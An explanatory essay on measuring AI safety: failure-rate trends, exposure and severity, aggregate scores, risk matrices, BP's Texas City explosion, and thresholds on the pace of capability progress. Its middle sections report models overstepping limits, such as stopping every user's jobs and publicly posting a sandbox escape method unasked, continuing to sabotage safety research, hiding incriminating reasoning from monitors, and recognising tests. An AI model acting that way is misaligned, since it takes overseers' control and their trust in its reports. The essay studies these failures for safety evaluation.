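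A test can no longer show a trend once models saturate it. Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's test of whether a user can override higher-priority instructions, so later models can hardly improve on that score. OpenAI has already retired two older tests of malicious instructions because recent models saturated them.

Even an unchanged test can give misleading results if the new model is harder to grade. In the Codex comparison, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. To explain the whole fall, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. Missed misbehaviour is probably not the whole explanation, because Astra also did better in simulated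 workplaces, where OpenAI looked for bad outcomes such as leaked data. With the default user instructions, 3.0% of Astra's tasks ended badly, compared with 8.0% of Sol's.

Evaluation awareness raises a similar doubt. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the Codex tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Training a model on something close to the test can also improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI built some of its tests after Astra had finished training, which rules out direct training on those.

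### Failure rate, exposure and severity

Even a real fall in the failure rate does not have to mean less harm. Roughly,

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity

where severity is the average damage per failure. Suppose that the old version carries out a million tasks a month and fails badly on 1 in 10,000, which makes 100 incidents. The new version fails half as often, but people like it and give it ten million tasks. It will cause 500 incidents a month, five times as many. If each incident also does twice as much damage, because people trust the new version with more important systems, expected harm is ten times what it was.

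In the Codex comparison, Astra had less than half as many severe flags as Sol on the same tasks. If employees gave Astra a little more than twice as many similar tasks, the number of severe flags would return to Sol's level.

In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure", meaning that its behaviour came closest to what Anthropic intended. In adversarial tests, attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, and behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. In a separate simulation that tempted the model to take destructive shortcuts, it took them 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier model. However, when external testers started the model partway through an attempt to undermine safety research, an early version continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later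 one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

Yet Anthropic also wrote that Mythos Preview "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger by taking them on harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, particularly if it is very good at hacking, and this raises severity. Its methods are often harder for users to follow. Users also have an incentive to give it more freedom and check its work less often, which raises exposure and makes it less likely that someone will stop a mistake in time. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

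This was partly based on Anthropic's experience of a few dozen significant incidents while its own staff were using the model, nearly all of them with earlier versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another escaped from a secured test computer, as instructed, but then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic attributes the rise in incidents mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behaviour in the earlier versions.

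The audit had not prepared Anthropic for how serious these incidents would be. Anthropic ran it regularly during training, but it could not reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. A special 24-hour review before staff began using the model also missed the most worrying behaviour. The lower failure rates were probably real for the situations that Anthropic tested. But the model's new abilities led staff to use it in situations that the audit hardly covered, and the falling rate was weak evidence that the model had become safer in those situations.

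Anthropic supports its claim about risk with an argument rather than by measuring exposure and severity and multiplying them. That is reasonable when both are this uncertain, but readers can't tell from the published failure rates whether the risk rose slightly or a great deal. Exposure is the factor that a developer can change most quickly. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners for defensive security work because of its hacking abilities, which reduces expected harm even if the failure rate stays the same.

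To estimate exposure, developers need tests that resemble real use. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted an estimate of how often safety-relevant behaviour occurs in conversations broadly representative of its recent traffic. Such an estimate is closer to what a release committee needs than a failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI did not see more undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulation may have exaggerated a minor problem, or the trial with users may have been too small to reveal a rare one.

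### What trends are good for

Difficult prompts are useful for detecting a change in a model's failure rate, but they are a poor guide to how much harm the model will do. Detecting a fall from 8% to 4% takes about 430 prompts per version, compared with 3,679 for a fall from 1% to 0.5%. A developer who collects prompts on which models often fail can therefore detect a halving of the failure rate with about an eighth as many prompts. OpenAI describes its tests of factual errors as "a sensitive research signal over time", not a measure of how often errors occur in ChatGPT, and calls its jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive". Researchers can use both kinds of result to decide whether a new training method is worth keeping, but neither could support a fixed limit on harm in real use.

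A trend can also remain useful when the judge is less capable than the model. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots cancel out in a comparison, just as a constant bias does. The judge has to understand aligned behaviour well enough to rate it, but not perfectly. The comparison fails if the judge's blind spots hide the whole change. This is more likely if the new model misbehaves in ways the judge has never seen, so it is worth having people read some of the answers even when the scores look stable.

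Trends can give early warning of a problem even when no one has a credible threshold for it. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning gave its monitors less information than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. No one knows how readable a model's reasoning must be for a release to be safe. OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing its better behaviour in alignment tests, but warned that if future models continue the decline, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is now investigating what caused the change and whether it can reverse it, and is exploring monitoring methods that use a model's internal activity instead.

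## What does one score hide when it combines different harms?

An aggregate score combines results on several kinds of harm into one number. Any such score, such as an overall failure rate, can improve while the most dangerous failures become more common, even if the prompts are unchanged and the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 10,000 prompts. On 9,000 of them a failure would be mild, such as an insulting joke. On the other 1,000 it would be severe, such as usable advice on poisoning someone.

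| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on 9,000 mild prompts | 180 (2.0%) | 90 (1.0%) |
| Failures on 1,000 severe prompts | 1 (0.1%) | 10 (1.0%) |
| All failures | 181 (1.81%) | 100 (1.00%) |

Version B is safer by the overall rate, with 45% fewer failures, but it fails ten times as often on the severe prompts. Chance is a poor explanation for this difference, because if both versions were equally prone to severe failures, version B would have at least ten of the eleven severe failures less than 1% of the time.

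Version B has 90 fewer mild failures than version A but nine more severe ones, so it is worse if one severe failure counts for more than ten mild ones. Few people would think that ten insulting jokes are as bad as one usable poisoning recipe, but in the overall rate a single joke counts as much as the recipe.

### What each way of combining harms assumes

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Safer version | Value judgment |
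|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all prompts | 1.81% | 1.00% | B | A severe failure is as bad as one mild failure |
| Average of the two category rates | 1.05% | 1.00% | B, narrowly | A severe failure is as bad as nine mild ones |
| Severity weights of 1 and 100 | 280 points | 1,090 points | A | A severe failure is as bad as 100 mild ones |
| Worst category | 2.0% | 1.0% | B | Only the highest failure rate matters, whatever the harm |
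| Separate limits of 3% (mild) and 0.5% (severe) | Passes both | Fails the severe limit | A | Fewer mild failures can't make up for too many severe ones |

Averaging the two category rates stops the larger category from dominating, but the relative weight of a failure then depends on how many prompts each category has. A severe failure counts as much as nine mild ones here only because the test has nine times as many mild prompts. If the developer wrote another 9,000 mild prompts, a severe failure would count as much as 18 mild ones.

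Severity weights make explicit how many mild failures count as much as one severe failure, but benchmark developers rarely use them carefully. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Many use a scale such as 1 to 5 without explaining whether a 5 is five times as bad as a 1 or a million times. If a developer adds up such ratings, a severe failure counts for at most five mild ones, and version B wins with the lower total, 140 points to 185.

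Yu and colleagues chose weights more carefully for their trial benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They used experts' judgments to weight the four levels of a clinical scale at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The most serious level therefore counts ten times as much as the least serious level with a nonzero weight. With those two weights, versions A and B would tie at 19 points each, and a slight change in the experts' judgments would decide which version looked safer.

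Very large weights bring back the problem of small samples. If a severe failure counts for 1,000 mild ones, version A scores 1,180 points, of which 1,000 come from a single answer. Another run might find no severe failures and score around 180, or find three and score around 3,180. To get a stable score with weights like these, a developer needs many more prompts that test for severe failures.

In this example, the worst-category rule favours version B, because the highest failure rate is version A's rate for insulting jokes. The rule works better when the categories are about equally serious and an attacker can choose between them, since attackers will look for the weakest point. For this reason, it makes sense that OpenAI uses a worst-case figure as the aggregate result for its jailbreak tests.

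Separate limits allow no trade-offs between categories. In the table, a version passes only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below the limit in every category. Version A had one severe failure in 1,000 prompts, which gives an upper bound of about 0.47%, just below the 0.5% limit. Version B's upper bound is about 1.7%, so it fails.

The rule can also be too strict. It would stop a version with 300 mild failures and no severe ones, which many people would prefer to either A or B. A developer could avoid this by dropping the limit on mild failures and tracking them as a trend signal instead. Fewer limits also mean fewer chances of a false alarm.

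### Changing the mix of prompts

Which version scores better also depends on how many prompts of each kind the developer uses. If 6,000 of the 10,000 prompts were severe and the failure rates within each category stayed the same, version A would fail 86 times (0.86%) and version B 100 times (1.00%). B would then score worse than A instead of better.

A version can even get worse in every category while its overall rate improves. Suppose version C fails on 2.4% of mild prompts and 0.2% of severe ones, both worse than version A. If the developer tests it on a new set with 6,000 mild prompts and 4,000 severe ones, it fails 152 times, or 1.52%. That looks better than version A's 1.81% on the old set. On the old set, version C would have scored 2.18%. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

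Keeping the mix fixed solves the problem for a trend, but a release committee also has to ask whether the mix resembles real use. If only one relevant request in 1,000 were severe, a million requests would include 999,000 mild ones and 1,000 severe ones. At the same failure rates as before, version B would make 9,990 fewer mild failures than version A and nine more severe ones. Version B would be worse only if one severe failure counted for more than 1,110 mild ones, so whether it is an improvement is now much more debatable.

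Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each category's failure rate by how common such requests are in real conversations. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of requests for sexual content. Requests of the second kind are also far more common. Their formula gives about one failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.)

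This correction is useful, but self-harm would contribute almost nothing to a total of the corrected results. One self-harm failure would have to count as much as about 800 sexual-content failures for the two categories to matter equally. Weighting by exposure but not by severity is therefore itself a strong value judgment.

The benchmark on teenagers' mental health accounts for both how far a model's answers fall short and how many conversations it has. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimate that Sol has about 20 times as many of these conversations each month. They estimate that its total burden of potential harm is only about 14 times as large, because its answers fell short by less on average. They intend the estimate for comparing models and setting priorities, not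 for counting how many teenagers were harmed.

### One grade for twelve hazards

AILuminate, from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, is a prominent example of a benchmark that reduces many harms to one grade. The paper *AILuminate* lists 12 hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, defamation and intellectual property. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists 12,000 private prompts in each language for the official test and another 12,000 public ones for practice. Version 1.0 dates from December 2024, and MLCommons' published grading scale is still the one for that version.

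| Grade | Share of responses that break the benchmark's rules |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference model's share |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses |

MLCommons builds the reference model by combining the results of the two publicly downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that did best on the benchmark. It grades each system it tests both overall and on each hazard.

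The worked example shows why the hazard grades matter. Suppose the reference model fails on 2.5% of all prompts and 0.5% of the severe ones. Version A would get an overall grade of Good and version B Very Good, but on the severe prompts alone, A would get Very Good and B only Fair. Yet MLCommons lets companies advertise the overall grade by itself, provided they name the system, language, benchmark version and date.

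An overall grade of Excellent can hide a serious weakness in one category. The grade requires a failure rate below 0.1%, which allows up to 11 failures in 12,000 responses. If the prompts were divided equally among the 12 hazards, all 11 failures could concern indiscriminate weapons, a failure rate of 1.1% in that category.

A grade also discards information useful for tracking trends. A system's failure rate can triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference model's, and the system will still be graded Good. Because four of the five grades are relative, a system's grade could also fall if MLCommons adopted a safer reference model, even if the system stayed the same. Using Good as a release gate would require evidence that failing up to 1.5 times as often as a composite of two small models is acceptable.

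The score gives some harms a weight of zero by leaving them out. Version 1.0 omits hazards, such as bias, that appear only in longer conversations or repeated interactions. A developer's grade can therefore improve while these problems get worse.

### Separate results in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports its tests of prohibited content, which use deliberately difficult prompts, by category and without an overall score. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of unsafe answers rose from 20.0% to 29.2% for gore and fell from 6.2% to 2.7% for sexual content involving minors. An average of all eight categories would hide both changes, because it rises only from 6.9% to 7.0%.

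Readers who see the separate results can decide how much each change matters. OpenAI's gore category is narrow and excludes help with committing violence, so many people would accept a somewhat worse result there in return for better protection of children. A rule that scores each model by its worst category would instead count the overall change as a deterioration, because gore had the highest failure rate in both models.

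The categories themselves are aggregates. OpenAI merged its previous "hate" and "harassment" tests for this card because they overlapped. In the merged score, a rise in harassment can offset a fall in hate without readers noticing.

OpenAI also combines safety with usefulness in one test, which measures whether a model can finish a task without overwriting data it should leave alone. GPT-5.5 and its successor, Sol, both get a combined score of 44%. But GPT-5.5 scores 88% on avoiding unwanted overwriting alone, while Sol scores 83%. OpenAI publishes both measures, but a release committee that saw only the combined score could have concluded that Sol was as careful as GPT-5.5.

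OpenAI also forecast Sol's behaviour in ordinary use by replaying the last turn of past ChatGPT conversations. It expected about the same amount of prohibited content on average as from GPT-5.5, but the changes in two categories were larger than its threshold for noise. Prohibited sexual content rose from about 0.05% to 0.07% of conversation turns, and unacceptable mental health responses fell from about 0.03% to 0.02%. Based on these rounded figures, every 100,000 turns would contain 20 more with prohibited sexual content and ten fewer with unacceptable mental health responses. Across these two categories combined, Sol is an improvement if an unacceptable mental health response is more than twice as harmful as a piece of prohibited sexual content.

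The two sets of tests gave opposite results for sexual content. Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the difficult prompts (5.2% unsafe answers versus 5.6%) but was forecast to do 40% worse in ordinary traffic. So even within one category, the result can depend on which requests the developer includes. OpenAI judged that the forecast rate was still low enough to meet its safety bar.

### Why risk matrices can rank risks wrongly

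Organisations often combine likelihood and severity with a risk matrix, a table that turns ratings such as "occasional" and "moderate" into a priority such as "medium". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these tables can give a smaller risk a higher priority than a larger one.

Suppose a matrix classifies hazards with a yearly chance above 10% as "frequent", those between 1% and 10% as "occasional", and losses between $10,000 and $1 million as "moderate". One hazard has a 9% chance of causing a $900,000 loss each year, so its expected cost is $81,000 a year. Another has an 11% chance of causing an $11,000 loss, so its expected cost is $1,210 a year. Both losses are moderate, but the first hazard is occasional and the second is frequent. The matrix therefore ranks the second hazard higher, although the first has an expected cost about 67 times as high.

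Errors like this are more likely when common hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox says matrices can be "worse than useless" in such cases, leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI harms often follow this pattern, since models produce rude answers far more often than usable help with weapons. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, he found.

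*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which even a matrix from a US military standard puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but defends them as a way to keep a workshop focused and get people talking about the risks, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. That is a fair defence of a matrix as an aid to discussion, but a developer that blocked releases only when a cell turned red would need the ratings to be right.

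### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge its safety, and that their improvement had given it "a false sense of confidence" that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

The injury rate is the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. It mostly reflects accidents that hurt one person at a time, such as falls. Preventing explosions and chemical releases (process safety) depends on other work, such as maintaining pipes and testing alarms. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) notes that the US regulator's version of the rate leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted each death the same as an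 injury.

In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". In the previous few months, a burst pipe had caused a fire that did $30 million in damage, and a contractor had died in a fall. Two more workers died that September. Releases of hazardous material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process-safety tasks completed fell from 95% to 79%, and the manager responsible said the decline began after BP stopped using this measure to calculate bonuses.

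Combining reports from different refineries hid more of the problem. The figures that formally reached the head of BP's refining and marketing division no longer showed each refinery separately. A 2004 report to the group's chief executive praised "real advancements" in safety across the division without mentioning the three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year.

Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". A senior BP safety official told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved. In effect, the executives used a trend in minor accidents to decide whether the plant was safe enough.

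Giving deaths more weight in BP's injury rate would not have been enough to make it reflect the risk of an explosion, because an explosion that has not happened yet adds nothing to the count. BP needed measures of the conditions that lead to explosions, such as leaks and overdue inspections. Similarly, an AI developer cannot learn much about its safeguards against weapons misuse from a low rate of insulting answers.

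BP had some of the right figures, including the number of leaks, but the panel found that the company apparently did not understand or accept what they meant. Reporting a severe risk separately therefore helps only if someone has to act on the result. The panel recommended that BP develop a dedicated set of process-safety indicators, covering accidents and the conditions that precede them, and that managers and the board use these indicators to monitor its refineries.

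### When an aggregate score is useful

Aggregate scores are popular because they are easy to compare and understand. The US injury rate lets people compare workplaces of different sizes and industries. A customer choosing between chatbots may not have time to study 12 separate results. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons argues for grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with".

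Combining results also reduces noise, which is why broad indices of AI capability combine them too. Suppose a new training method cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% in each of 12 categories. For each version of the model, detecting this in every category separately, with 80% power in each, takes about 3,679 prompts per category, or roughly 44,000 in total. Pooling the categories reduces the total to 3,679. This makes an aggregate a good trend signal for a product team, as long as the mix of prompts and the weights stay fixed and the categories tend to improve together. The team should still check the separate results, because opposite changes can cancel out.

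A release gate needs a limit on the worst harms, and an aggregate provides only a very loose one. Suppose that the developer in the worked example releases any version with an overall failure rate of at most 1.5%. The gate stops version A and passes version B. It would also pass a version with 150 failures that were all severe, which is a failure rate of 15% on the severe prompts. In general, the failure rate in a category can be as high as

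overall limit / category's share of the prompts

To keep severe failures below 0.5% with this gate alone, the developer would have to set the overall limit at 0.05%, or five failures in 10,000 prompts. Mild failures alone would then put both versions many times over the limit and block them. It makes more sense to give severe harms their own limits and reserve a weighted total, with weights stated in advance, for harms that people would reasonably trade against each other, such as insulting jokes and spam.

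## Can a rate of change serve as a threshold?

An aggregate score is a good way to track progress, and Anthropic also uses one as part of a threshold. Under its current policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress crosses one of four capability thresholds if automated research is a likely cause. This threshold depends on how fast the score is rising, whatever its level. A rate is harder to measure than a level, and by the time a developer has enough data to measure it, much of the progress has already happened.

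### What Anthropic means by doubling

The threshold concerns AI systems that can fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically accelerate it. Anthropic's worry is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. One way to cross the threshold is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

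- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- It is plausible that much of this comes from automating research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The pace has to be double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

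Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. Anthropic's example is a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 9×. Two such years multiply to 81×, so a year at double speed has to reach 81×. A year with an 18× scale-up would be only about 1.3 times as fast as normal, because

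log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3, whereas log 81 / log 9 = 2

Doubling the number of researchers, or the amount each one gets done, would not double the pace either. Anthropic expects diminishing returns, so that would take far more than twice the effort.

The baseline can also rise. Suppose a capability score normally goes up by 15 points a year, so the threshold is twice that, or 30. If human researchers then find a better training method that raises the pace to 28 points for three generations, the baseline becomes 28 and the threshold 56. This makes sense for a rule meant to detect AI's own contribution. But it differs from the fixed baselines that developers use for weapons, and progress can become much faster without crossing the threshold.

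### From hundreds of benchmarks to one slope

Anthropic introduced its measurement of the pace of capability progress in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks into one capability score. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

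The index relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, so a model doesn't need to take every test.

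Anthropic then plots its own models by date. It keeps only those that beat all its earlier ones, chooses a point where the trend might bend, and fits a straight line on each side. The result is

slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope

A ratio of 2 means that the score has been rising twice as fast since the bend.

Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot have doubled its pace. Anthropic still has to find the cause of any speedup it sees. This reasoning is sound for the threshold as Anthropic defines it, but it could miss the start of a feedback loop, because progress would continue at the same rate if AI was making up for human researchers running out of good ideas.

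### A result on both sides of two

For Mythos Preview, the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models Anthropic chose as the bend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, just under double. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. If Anthropic had set a threshold on the ratio, its choice of bend could have decided whether the model passed.

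The higher figure is based on very little data. With the bend at Opus 4.6, the later line uses at most two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months apart. Over such a short interval, a one-point error in the difference between their scores changes the slope by about six points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the ratio would have been close to 2.

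The lower figure is also sensitive to small changes in the earlier slope. If that slope had been 14.4 instead of 15.5, the ratio would have been 2. Nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave the slope for models up to Opus 4.6 as 13.6.

Mythos Preview's score is uncertain too, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. In the formula above, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark raises the estimated capability about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%. A few errors in a benchmark's answer key can therefore change a top model's score a lot. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were "quite large". This method can't account for hard benchmarks that nobody has written yet.

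Dividing one slope by another also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Whether it does depends on the shape of the curve in the formula. A different curve could rank the models in the same order but stretch the top of the scale, which would change the ratio.

Anthropic checked whether the ratio changed when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method.

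A straight line with one bend may also be the wrong shape for the trend. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI capabilities, it compared seven kinds of trend, including a single straight line, a line with a bend, and several smooth curves. For the line with a bend, it used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified the bend. If progress is accelerating smoothly, there is no bend, and the ratio depends on where the analyst splits the curve.

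More data would help but would take time to collect. Suppose the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year. A new model would be only 2.5 points above the old line after two months, and 7.5 points above it after six. On the public index, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If Anthropic's errors are of similar size, a doubling could take about half a year to show up clearly in a single model, and by then AI would have made a year's progress at the old pace. Anthropic's rule allows for this delay by covering a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. But an expected doubling is a forecast, and people can disagree about a forecast even more than about a slope.

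### Later models and the line

In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic reports that the model scored about 1.0 points above a straight trend line through eight earlier models, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the same line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it did not advance the frontier and did not affect the slope ratio.

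This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview widely only since late February, so it had little time to speed up work on Opus 4.7. A developer can also get a model above the line by making it larger and more expensive, without any change in the pace of research.

The public index suggests that Anthropic's acceleration was more than the effect of one unusual model. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, finds that Anthropic's best scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025 and have followed a roughly straight line since, although the data are sparse and noisy. The change is visible without Mythos Preview or any of Anthropic's internal tests, and it came close to the release of Opus 4.5, where the bend that gave Anthropic its ratio of 1.86 occurs. The best guess may therefore be that Anthropic's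 rate of progress roughly doubled, so the decision depends on the cause.

### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic concluded that it did not. Its most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic says it can't publish the details because the research is sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more information. It also looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

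Anthropic also points out that the slope is backward-looking, since the bend could have been caused by the models that helped build Mythos Preview but not by Mythos Preview itself. This is a serious limitation for a release decision, because the committee needs to know how the new model will affect the pace of research, and that effect will show only in its successors.

To estimate that effect, Anthropic started from its staff's own estimate that the model made them about four times as productive. Productivity does not translate directly into progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. A simple way to express this is

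speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^e

where e, the elasticity, is between 0 and 1. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one its staff reported. If that means a gain of 40×, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. But if e were 0.4, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, and a gain of less than six times would be enough to double it. The system card gives no figure for the elasticity, so readers can't judge how much room there is for error. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, agrees with the general conclusion that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly.

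Reasoning training is a good alternative explanation for Anthropic's bend in late 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started training models to reason at length before answering. Nostalgebraist traces this acceleration to OpenAI's models and finds no sign of it in Anthropic's at the time, so Anthropic's models may have made the same one-time gain later. Nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI coding agents, which were not good enough then, so a gate based only on speed would have come close to a false alarm that year.

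Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model. The most important reason was that staff used the model daily, and it did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. The slope ratio gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, and the decision depended on interviews and judgment.

Measuring the cause directly may give better evidence about it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their computing power. It plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor these figures. If AI's share of the research were small, Anthropic would have a much stronger case that people were responsible for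 a bend in the trend. A large share would not prove that progress had doubled, since the work might be routine or computing power might be limiting progress.

### Limiting the level to control the pace

OpenAI has proposed controlling the pace without measuring it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that developers agree on common limits to how well their models predict text, alongside other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Each limit is a level, so a developer can check it with a single measurement. The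 pace then depends on how quickly developers reach the safety milestones.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Text consists of tokens, and before each one the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity is the average, over all the tokens, of

−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss, because pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, directly reduces it.

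Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects better training methods, which lower it even when the amount of training computation stays the same. Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so they could apply a loss threshold well before a release.

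Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. The log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures, much as Anthropic did with its index. The log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

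| Measure | Where the trend bends | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, its own best models | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic's index, its own best models | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Public index, best models from all companies | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity, its own models | February 2026 | 7.1 |

The ratio of 7.1 is so large because the earlier slope is very small, and it does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. The two kinds of measure also give different dates for when OpenAI sped up. In 2024, a gate based on the capability index would have come close to triggering,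 while a gate based on loss would have registered almost no change.

### The reply from Anthropic

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards good results to teach a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss even though o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127.

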